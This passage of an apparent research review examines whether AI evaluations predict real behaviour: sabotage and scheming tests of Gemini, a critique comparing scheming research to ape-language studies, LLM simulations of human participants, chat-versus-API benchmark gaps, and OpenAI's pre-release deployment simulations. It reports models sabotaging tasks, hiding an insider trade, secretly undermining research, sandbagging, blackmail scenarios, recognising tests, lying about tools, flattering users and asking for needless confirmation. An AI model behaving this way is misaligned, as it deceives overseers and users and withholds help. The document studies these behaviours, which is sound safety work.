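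Google DeepMind's results were more one-sided. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios that gave them a reason to commit sabotage, and found misbehaviour in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs. They traced many of these cases to overeagerness, meaning that the models played a role or pursued a goal too eagerly. Making the environments more realistic and removing nudges towards misbehaviour tended to bring the rate close to zero. In one scenario, deleting a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2 to 0.2 per cent.

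Misbehaviour decreased when the scenarios were made more realistic, which suggests that the artificial set-up had been inflating the rate. If the models had been behaving well only because they recognised a test, it should have increased. Recognising a test usually made Gemini act more safely, but occasionally the model misbehaved because it took the scenario for a test of its skill at deception. The near-zero rates do not guarantee good behaviour in deployment, because removing a nudge also removes a temptation that some real workplaces will contain.

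Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's actual alignment research code. The models sometimes schemed when the prompt encouraged them to act as independent agents or gave them a hidden goal, but not otherwise. They rarely suspected a test, and when they did, it was usually because of the added prompts. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* draws on similar experience to recommend giving instructions that have only one reasonable interpretation, avoiding hints about the behaviour of interest, and making the setting plausible.

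### Apes, language and scheming

Some critics think the problem with such studies goes beyond realism. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, who also work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language (*Lessons from a Chimp*, 2025). They use "scheming" to mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people do not want.

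Research on teaching sign language to apes began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers who had raised the animals collected such examples and rarely asked how often they would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

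Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in scheming research: reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory, and language that credits models with intentions. In one study of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. A simpler explanation is that models follow instructions. In a well-known blackmail scenario, the designers had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal. The critics propose a control for studies in which a model has conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and allowing a shutdown. Researchers would tell a model to recommend one dessert, let it learn that another is better, and check whether it wavers as much as it does in those studies. If it does, conflicting instructions explain the wavering without the menacing story.

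They also object to the term "evaluation awareness". A model that can sort transcripts into tests and real conversations need not know anything about its own situation, just as a program that tells indoor from outdoor photographs does not know where its computer is. This objection is fair for studies that only ask models to sort transcripts, but it is weaker when a model raises the possibility of a test unprompted during a task.

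Summerfield and colleagues quote a reply from researchers who run contrived tests. In one experiment, a model managing a share portfolio traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The experimenters said they were offering an "existence proof", not an estimate of how common such behaviour is. This repeats Mook's defence that an artificial experiment can show what can happen. The defence is persuasive in safety work, where a single disaster may be too many and waiting for natural examples would be reckless.

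An existence proof has to show the behaviour in question. The sandbagging study showed that models can underperform when asked to, not that they are inclined to. The trading experiment is better evidence of inclination because nobody told the model to lie, though the scenario put it under heavy pressure. Case studies by Anthropic are better evidence still. In one, a model secretly undermined a piece of AI research it objected to and let the work appear successful. It admitted what it had done only when questioned directly, and the dessert control would not explain this concealment.

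Nor does an existence proof supply a forecast. If people use a system $N$ times, a share $q$ of those uses contain the conditions that produced the misbehaviour, and the system misbehaves in a share $r$ of such cases, the expected number of incidents is

$$N \times q \times r$$

At best, a contrived test estimates $r$, the share of cases in which the test's conditions lead to an incident. Suppose $r$ is 2 per cent and a system handles ten million tasks a day. There will be about two incidents a day if the conditions occur in one task in 100,000, but only about one every fourteen years if they occur in one in a billion. Summerfield and colleagues are right that a scenario built to produce blackmail cannot show which of these cases holds, though nobody would know which conditions to look for without it, as their opponents rightly say.

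## Can results from models stand in for results from people?

Scheming tests are meant to support conclusions about AI systems, but some researchers give language models surveys and experiments to learn about people. They treat the models as simulated participants and use their answers in place of, or alongside, those of human subjects. These studies also need evidence that the models respond as people do, because a model's behaviour can be stable across versions, prompts and games and still differ from human behaviour.

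### How to simulate a participant

The simplest method is a demographic prompt. The researcher describes a person ("You are a 40-year-old Hispanic man"), adds the question that a human subject would see, and records the reply. Repeating this with thousands of profiles that match the makeup of a country's population produces a simulated national sample. A richer prompt contains an interview transcript or earlier survey answers from a real person, so that each simulation represents one individual. Researchers can also fine-tune a model, or train it further, on records of how people answered. Binz and colleagues made Centaur by fine-tuning a Llama model on data from 160 experiments. Finally, researchers can ask a model to forecast people's responses as an expert would, without playing the part of any of them.

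Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue for using language models to simulate people in research. Human samples are expensive, seldom representative, and distorted when some people decline to answer. Simulations might also address questions that no experiment on people can, such as the effects of a large, untried policy change. Anthis and colleagues concede that simulated answers vary too little, misrepresent some groups and are too agreeable, and that a model may match people for the wrong reasons and then fail in a new setting. They consider these problems solvable, and for now they recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploration, where a false lead does little harm.

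### Reruns of published experiments

One way to test simulated participants is to rerun experiments whose human results are known. Cui, Li and Zhou did this for 156 randomly selected experiments in psychology and management, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, counting a success when the direction and statistical significance both matched. But the models also gave significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. If both figures came from the same model, a significant simulated result would be almost no evidence of a human effect, since it would appear about as often without one as with one. Some of the null results in people may be real effects that the original studies missed, but such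 misses would have to be very common to explain the 83 per cent.

The share of main effects that the models reproduced fell from 77 to 42 per cent on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Across the experiments, simulated and human effect sizes correlated at about 0.5. Cui and colleagues first circulated these results in 2024, so the models tested are now several generations old.

GPT-4, also an old model by now, was better at predicting the results of a different set of experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In their 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers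 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations stayed high for studies that had not been posted publicly before GPT-4's training data ended, so the accuracy did not come only from memorised results. Correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions at once.

The difference between 0.85 and 0.5 may partly reflect the human data. Small samples give noisy effect sizes, which no model can predict well, but Hewitt and colleagues chose large, representative studies. Their result is also less surprising because laypeople forecast the effects well too. Anthis and colleagues give correlations, adjusted for measurement error, of 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.84 for laypeople. Forecasts are most useful where people would guess wrongly, and Anthis and colleagues point out that Hewitt's team did not report GPT-4's accuracy on those effects separately.

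Success also depends on the kind of effect. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) tested 133 published findings on the effects of media. The simulations reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76 per cent) but only 6 of 22 interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Interactions often fail to replicate in people too, so some of the original findings may be wrong. The low rate still matters to a company that wants to know which customers an advertisement will persuade, because that question is about an interaction.

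### What an interview adds

Most of those tests simulated a population, but Park, Zou and colleagues simulated particular people in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which first appeared in 2024. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their life story and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own responses were.

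The 2024 version reported that the simulations predicted people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as people reproduced their own answers when asked again. A November 2026 revision replaces that result and uses a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers withheld each person's answers to the questions being predicted.

| Measure | Demographic prompt | Interview and survey answers | People |
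|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers that match the person's own | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (after two weeks) |
| Spread of survey answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between two survey questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's (median) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Average error in economic games, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 (after two weeks) |

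Predicting the sample's most common answer to each survey question for everyone would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time, so the demographic prompts added almost nothing. The headline figure in the 2024 version divided accuracy by the consistency of people's own answers. By that measure the richest prompts score 92 per cent, but the most common answer also scores 75 per cent.

With demographic prompts, the simulations agreed more with a simulation of no particular person than with the person they represented (75 against 61 per cent). When the prompts combined interviews and surveys, the simulations agreed more with the person they represented (73 against 64 per cent). Fine-tuning an open model on other participants' data raised survey accuracy further, to 75.2 per cent.

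None of this improved predictions in the economic games. Predicting the average choice for every player gave an error of 0.28, about the same as any of the prompted simulations. The simulations' choices stayed closer to those of a player who only wants to maximise earnings. An interview may show what people say they value but not what they do when money is at stake.

The experimental effects were still almost five times too large. Here an effect size is Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers:

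$$d = \frac{\bar y_1 - \bar y_0}{s}$$

When simulated answers vary too little, $s$ is too small and $d$ too large. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, found extreme cases at low temperatures, where models gave nearly the same answer every time. One effect reached 21.6, while none in the human studies they used exceeded 2. Low variation probably explains only part of the inflation that Park and colleagues found, and the simulated participants must also have reacted more strongly to the treatments than people did. If the simulated answers in the experiments had 0.70 of the human spread, as in the survey, that would multiply $d$ by only 1/0.70, or about 1.4, whereas the demographic prompts inflated effects by a factor of 8.2.

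If a simulation inflates an effect, researchers who use it to plan a study will recruit too few people. A comparison of two groups needs about 390 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2. If a simulation inflated that effect 4.9 times, researchers would plan for only 16 people in each group, which would give them less than a 10 per cent chance of detecting it.

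Across five experiments, simulated and human effect sizes had a correlation of 0.92, but with so few experiments the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. In one of the five, people showed no significant effect. Only the simulations prompted with interviews also showed none, while the demographic prompts produced a significant positive effect and the survey prompts a significant negative one.

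### Mixed results from games

Games allow a more precise comparison, because researchers can see whether models and people respond alike when the payoffs or partners change. In the 11–20 game, two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Requesting 20 is safe, 19 beats 20, 18 beats 19, and so on, so a request indicates how many steps ahead the player has thought. The typical request among the 108 people in the original experiment was 17.

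Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models. All except GPT-3.5 mostly requested 19 or 20. Changing the language of the prompt, or telling the model to act as a rational player or a human one, shifted some models' requests but did not make them resemble people's. Centaur also failed to match the human results, despite its training on human behaviour. Only a GPT-4o fine-tuned on the human results matched them, and Gao and colleagues believe it was just copying them.

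The models date from early 2024, so their failure is out of date, but it is still worth copying the check of whether they could recite each game's rules. They could do this for more famous games that test the same kind of reasoning, but not for the 11–20 game. Earlier studies had found them as good as people at one of the famous games, and that performance may have come partly from memory.

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with more than 500 people who had played 121 games at a games festival in Barcelona. The games differed only in two of the payoffs. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reproduced people's pattern of cooperation across the games with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the equilibrium predictions of game theory. A Qwen model's choices were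 much closer to the equilibrium than to people's choices, and a Mistral model's choices were close to neither. A researcher who had picked one of these other models, which are the same size as the Llama model, would have drawn a different conclusion about simulated participants.

The match also depended on how the researchers prompted the model. When Llama answered with a single letter, its choices looked almost random. The human pattern appeared after the researchers rewrote the instructions, had the model reason in steps, and used a second model to discard answers that contained logical errors. These measures are sensible, but the researchers were in effect searching for a prompt when they already knew the human results, so 0.89 may be too high. A fairer test would use games that people have not yet played. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had Llama play 320 such games and preregistered an experiment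 to check its predictions, but they left running it to future work.

A model can also match people's average behaviour but miss the effect of a treatment. In a 2022 experiment, people played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds and cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner, but only 28.5 per cent when their partners were shuffled. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, October 2026) tested five small open models on both versions. Qwen cooperated in every round of both, and Gemma and Falcon stayed above 87 per cent. Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners were shuffled, with Phi rising from 28 to 50 per cent. Phi's average over the two versions was 39 per cent, close to the human average of 42, even though shuffling made people cooperate less.

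This is a small study, with one run per model and version and no statistical tests. It is reasonable evidence against using these five models as stand-ins for people, but it provides little evidence about stronger ones.

### Predicting an effect and producing it

Current models often predict an experiment's effect correctly but don't show it when they act as participants. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Bias Cascade*, using 30 tasks based on classic social experiments and eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Luna. Each model first read a description of an experiment and predicted the direction of the effect. Then copies of the model acted as the participants, seeing only what a participant would see, and the researchers computed the effect from their actions. A model's score was the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the opposite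 direction.

The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 for its predictions and 0.453 for its simulations. In the simulations, 66 per cent of results went in the right direction and 21 per cent in the wrong one. All eight models scored lower for simulations than for predictions. Giving GLM-5.3 its own prediction before the simulation raised the score only to 0.520, which is within the range of chance.

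Zheng and colleagues use two constructed examples to explain how this can happen. Suppose people cooperate only if they believe cooperation benefits them, and a policy raises the share who believe this from 25% to 75%. Cooperation rises by 50 percentage points. In a simulated population that has the same beliefs but always cooperates, the policy has no effect on cooperation.

In the other example, two players each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. If neither sees the other's first choice, both repeat their own, and they match half the time. If the second player sees the first player's choice, a person copies it and the pair always matches, while a simulated player does the opposite and the pair never matches. Every player still chooses 1 half the time, so comparing individual choices would show no difference between people and models, even though seeing the other player's choice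 has opposite effects on how often they match.

The experimental results fit this account. Simulations did worse when more steps separated the treatment from the outcome, and worst on tasks about networks and communication, where the average score was 0.011. The size of the gap is less certain. The tasks come from classic studies, so some correct predictions may come from memorized published results. The scoring also assigns a direction to any difference, however small, so chance fluctuations can count as reversals. GLM-5.3's simulation score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 depending on the wording of one shared instruction.

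Asking the model directly looks like the better method if the aim is only to predict the direction of an effect. But its answer is a forecast and cannot be analysed as if it were data from participants.

### Why resemblance in one setting is not enough

Researchers often defend simulated participants by showing that a model's answers resemble people's in one setting, then rely on the model in a related setting without human data. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation and argue that even a close resemblance in the first setting cannot rule out bias in the second.

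An econometric framework by Ludwig and colleagues sets two conditions for safely replacing people with a model. One is that both the test scenarios and the others the researcher wants to generalise to are uncontaminated. Researchers can rarely verify this for the strongest models.

The second condition is that the model's errors leave the quantity of interest unchanged. Even small errors can change it. Suppose supporters of one party give $30 to a charity on average and supporters of another give $20, and the model predicts $28 and $22. If the groups are the same size, the model's overall average of $25 is right, but the predicted difference between the parties is $6 instead of $10. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which predictions that were right 90 per cent of the time biased an estimate by about 30 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained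 the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

To check the second condition, researchers need to know how the errors vary with the factors they are studying. That requires human answers from the new setting, and researchers who already had enough of those would not need the model.

One could object that no generalisation is guaranteed to hold, including those psychologists have long made from their own students to people in general. If a model has accurately predicted the results of many randomly chosen experiments of one kind, that is also good reason to expect it to be accurate on the next experiment of that kind. Hullman and colleagues accept a version of this for scenarios drawn at random from a defined population, like Manning and Horton's games.

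But accuracy measured on such a sample is an average over the population, and the prediction for a single experiment can be far off. Even with a correlation of 0.85, and after correcting for inflated effects, the typical error is about half the standard deviation of the effects. The record also doesn't cover scenarios outside the population. By the argument of Hullman and colleagues, simulations can therefore serve as forecasts with a known track record, but they can't replace measurement.

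### Correcting the model with a small human sample

Statistical calibration uses a model's answers without assuming that they are right. Researchers collect simulated answers for a large sample, and both human and simulated answers for a small one. The small sample shows how far off the model is, and they correct the large one accordingly. For an average, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar f_N + (\bar y_n - \bar f_n)$$

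where $\bar f_N$ is the model's mean over the large sample of $N$ simulated people. The means $\bar y_n$ and $\bar f_n$ are the human and simulated results for the same $n$ people.

Suppose researchers want to know what share of adults would donate to a charity. The model simulates 10,000 adults and 70 per cent of them donate. Of 200 real people, 45 per cent donate, while the model had predicted 68 per cent for those same 200. The estimate is

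$$0.70 + (0.45 - 0.68) = 0.47$$

The correction subtracts the model's 23-point overestimate. The model predicted a donation rate of 68 per cent for these 200 people and 70 per cent for the large sample, which suggests that the 200 were a little less generous than average. The corrected result is therefore slightly above the 45 per cent observed among them.

The method works even if the model is badly biased, but it depends on other assumptions. The 200 people and the 10,000 profiles must come from the same population, or the researchers must reweight them to correct for the difference. If the 200 are all students, their answers correct only the model's errors about students. The model must not have been trained on the small sample's answers, or it will look more accurate than it is. The small sample must also be large enough to estimate the error reliably. Calibration removes bias on average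 over many studies, but any single estimate can still be wrong.

How much it saves depends on how well the model predicts individuals. The simple formula can even do harm. If the correlation $\rho$ between human and simulated answers is 0.35, the standard error in the example is about 0.039, compared with 0.035 for the 200 people alone. Newer versions therefore give the model's answers a weight that depends on how informative they are. With the best weight, the combined data are as precise as a purely human sample of about

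$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}}$$

people. At a correlation of 0.35, the 200 people are then worth 227, and no number of extra simulated participants can bring this above 228. At 0.7 they are worth 385.

Savings in practice have been at the low end. In a study described by Hullman and colleagues, Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which raised the effective sample to at most 11,275. Another team, working with 100 human answers to each of two large surveys, gained up to 14 per cent. Better models should raise these figures, but only up to a limit, because people are partly unpredictable. In the study by Park and colleagues, people's answers changed about a fifth of the time within two weeks.

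A gain of 13 per cent may not justify the extra work when 200 more volunteers are easy to find, but it is worth more in a large medical trial where each participant is expensive. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) apply the approach to randomised experiments. They work out when the corrections improve precision, and provide software for dividing a budget between human data and predictions.

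### Exploring and confirming

Whether uncorrected simulations are acceptable depends on whether a study with people follows. In exploratory research, a simulation suggests which hypothesis or design to try next, and the real study is then run with people. In confirmatory research, the simulated result is itself the evidence for a claim about people. Hullman and colleagues accept uncorrected simulations for exploration but not for confirmation, and Anthis and colleagues currently recommend a similar approach.

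Using a model to screen hypotheses before testing them on people is worthwhile only if it saves effort, and it saves none if true and false hypotheses pass at about the same rate. Suppose 10 of 100 hypotheses are true, and the model gives significant results for 81 per cent of the true ones and 83 per cent of the false ones. About 83 hypotheses will pass, of which about 8 are true, so the proportion of true hypotheses is still about one in ten.

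Saynova and colleagues had more success with studies from a large replication project. Eleven studies gave usable results with Mistral 7B at temperature 1. The model's results supported six of the original findings, five of which had also held up in people. This is encouraging, but the number of studies is small, and this was one of the better of 15 combinations of model and temperature. Some models also avoided false positives partly because their answers were nearly constant, and the researchers counted such answers as failures to replicate.

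Ranking hypotheses by predicted effect size is probably a better way to choose among them than testing for significance, because inflation that affects all predictions equally doesn't change their order. Small effects remain a problem, and much of social science is about them. In four simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues, the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

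Anthis and colleagues hope that simulations will eventually support complete studies, including studies that nobody could run on people. The two sides do disagree on this. Calibration needs human answers from the population and situation in question, and researchers cannot collect those for a policy that no country has tried or from people who died a century ago. They can test parts of such a simulation, such as how people respond to one element of the policy, but the examples by Zheng and colleagues show that correct parts can still combine into a wrong result.

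## Do pre-release tests predict how a deployed system behaves?

Parts of an AI product that each work correctly can also combine to produce an unexpected result. Most of the tests described so far sent prompts to a model through an API. The public uses the same model, or a closely related one, through a product that adds layers of software, and each layer can change the answer. To predict what users will see, researchers must know what those layers do or test with them in place.

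### What a product adds to a model

Wang and colleagues divide the path from question to answer into nine layers, five of which differ clearly between a chat product and an API.

| Layer | In the chat product | Through the API | What the researchers did about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The company writes them | The developer writes them, or there are none | Imitated them in a separate experiment |
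| Routing | The company's software chooses what serves each request, perhaps by subscription or as part of an experiment | The developer names a model | Kept accounts alike, but could not observe the routing |
| Memory | Can include saved preferences and earlier chats | Contains only what the developer sends | Switched it off |
| Tools | Can start on their own, as web search does | Run only if the developer asks for them | Switched them off, or told Gemini not to search |
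| Filters and display | Can screen or reformat the reply | Returns the raw reply | Removed formatting, but could not observe filters |

The researchers switched off the chatbot's memory and tools before comparing it with the API. A chatbot that remembers past conversations and searches the web therefore differs from the API in more ways than the study measured.

### The same question by two routes

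Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families on nine benchmarks. Their software typed each question into a new chat in a web browser and sent the same text to the closest matching API within seconds. It did this five times per question and scored both sets of answers the same way.

Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs than in the products (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 5.6), and it was higher for all seven systems. Answers through the APIs were also more consistent. Two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9 per cent of the time, compared with 94.8 per cent in the products.

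Some individual gaps were much larger. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94 per cent through the API and 75 per cent in ChatGPT. Another benchmark uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each post is paired with a version that reverses who was at fault, and a model fails if it sides with the author in both. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 27 per cent of pairs through the API and 56 per cent in the chat product, so testing only the API would have seriously underestimated how often the product flatters its users. A few gaps went the other way. GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, did slightly better in ChatGPT on the bias test BBQ.

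The order of the systems changed too. The correlation between their API and product rankings averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks. It was 0.11 on MMLU, where the scores were close together, and 0.96 on a test of expert knowledge, where they ranged from about 12 to 63 per cent. An API ranking therefore predicts large differences between products fairly well but small ones poorly.

Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the products' behaviour by adjusting the APIs. Adding publicly circulated versions of the products' hidden instructions lowered consistency to about the products' level but barely changed the accuracy gap. In one case the match became far worse, with GPT-5.3 Instant's HellaSwag score through the API falling from 88 per cent to 63, compared with 91 in ChatGPT. The circulated text may be out of date, or other parts of the product may offset its effect.

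Changing the temperature and a related sampling setting had no significant effect on accuracy in any of eight comparisons, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight. These comparisons covered just two benchmarks, where the gaps were small, so they don't rule out reasoning as a cause of the larger gaps. Reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole WinoGrande gap, though, because GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off still scored 85 per cent through the API, ten points above the reasoning version in ChatGPT.

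The study's main limit is that companies don't reveal exactly which model answers in a chat window, so products could only be matched approximately to API models. Part of the gap may come from comparing two different models instead of from the surrounding software. This makes the cause harder to identify, but matters less to someone choosing a product, who will get the lower accuracy either way. The study also covered only one subscription level per company, and benchmark questions are unlike most conversations.

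### Replaying real conversations

A company can test its own product with all the layers in place. Before a release, though, it has no conversations between users and the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, borrow them from the previous model. The researchers work at OpenAI, and their method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
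2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
4. Have another model count each kind, following fixed instructions. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same count to real conversations with the new model.

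This is close to Brunswik's representative design, and unlike a contrived test it reflects how often the conditions for misbehaviour occur in real use.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. The other nine included inventing the results of tools, claiming to be working in the background, and stating in private reasoning that a test was under way. The "real rates" describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic, because the sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

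The forecast and the later count also include only what the grading model flags. If the grader misses a kind of deception, both will omit it, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

### How well did the forecasts do?

OpenAI already tested new models on difficult prompts, which are real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic. Changes in these rates from one model to the next might still predict whether error rates rise or fall in real use. Williams and colleagues compared the difficult prompts with the simulation on nine categories of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 of the 27 cases, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these 13 cases (92 per cent), and the difficult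 prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent).

The difference between the simulation and the difficult prompts is real but smaller than it looks. Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. Neither the old model nor the new one gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the test predicted no change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation gave 8 correct predictions and the difficult prompts gave 9, both little better than guessing.

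For the rates themselves, Williams and colleagues use multiplicative error, the larger of two ratios:

$$\max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}},\ \frac{\text{real rate}}{\text{forecast}}\right)$$

A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies has an error of 2 if the real rate is 5 or 20, and a perfect forecast has an error of 1. This suits rare events, where a difference of 15 cases in 100,000 looks negligible as a percentage but means four times as much harm. (To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers add half a case to every count.) According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was 1.5. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

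| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Error of the forecast | Error if rates had been assumed unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
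| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had done a search. The simulation predicted a rate far below the old one, but the real rate more than tripled. A company that relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Across 60 pairs of a category and a release, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But even a crude forecast will correlate strongly with the real rates, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that rates would not change from GPT-5.2. The median errors of the two methods are also nearly the same, at about 1.5.

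The researchers' formal test reached the same verdict. It scores a forecast $p$ by how improbable it makes the observed count of $K$ cases in $N$ replies:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

A lower score is better. The simulation beat the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Common behaviours carry the most weight in this average, and a few of them determined the result. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, but would have trailed by more if the average left out lying about tools, the category where it did best.

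Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes an assumption of no change hard to beat. The simulation beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. This is a reasonable defence, because assuming no change can never give warning of one. But before a release, a company has only the forecast and doesn't know which categories will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted rates at least 1.5 times above or below the previous real rates in eight categories, and only five of them moved in the predicted direction.

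The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. The team registered its first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release. Nobody on the team had looked at the real rates by then, so the new forecasts were still blind. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two mistakes, one of which was a figure for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts that it changed from 74 to 267.7.

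| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Better than unchanged rates? | Better than difficult prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes seen | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The researchers say that the last result in favour of the simulation should not count as confirmatory. Their full account of the revisions shows that the forecasts made before release did not convincingly beat either alternative.

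### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulated product differs from the real one (environment error), or because people talk to the new model about different things from those they discussed with the old one (conversation-sample error). Williams and colleagues separated the two after the release by running GPT-5.4 on the openings of its own real conversations. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations and $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for its simulated rate on its own. Then

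$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{\text{real rate}}$$

The first ratio on the right compares two sets of conversations in the same simulated environment, so it measures the error from the conversation sample. The second compares the simulated environment with the real one on conversations from the same release. The two errors can cancel. If the older conversations double the forecast and the artificial environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

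The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. Only forecasts for later releases can show how much the fix helps.

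The conversation-sample error was small across a series of fairly similar models, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that it will stay small when a model gains major new abilities or tools. Usage also changes while a model is in service. In the median category, the misbehaviour rate varied more within a single deployment than from one deployment to the next, although updates to the hidden instructions may partly explain this. The team now thinks it should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

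The simulation also covers only one reply, so it misses what happens after a strange answer, when the user may object, rephrase or give up. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### Can the model tell?

Real conversations contain few of the cues that make staged tests recognisable. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records and asked whether each was a test. The model labelled as tests 5.4 per cent of real conversations, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones, and at least 98.9 per cent of the records from every group of traditional tests. In some of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

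GPT-5.2's private reasoning followed the same pattern, mentioning an alignment test in 0.018 per cent of real conversations, against 1.2 to 26.8 per cent in traditional alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. This removes the most obvious reason to distrust the forecasts, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

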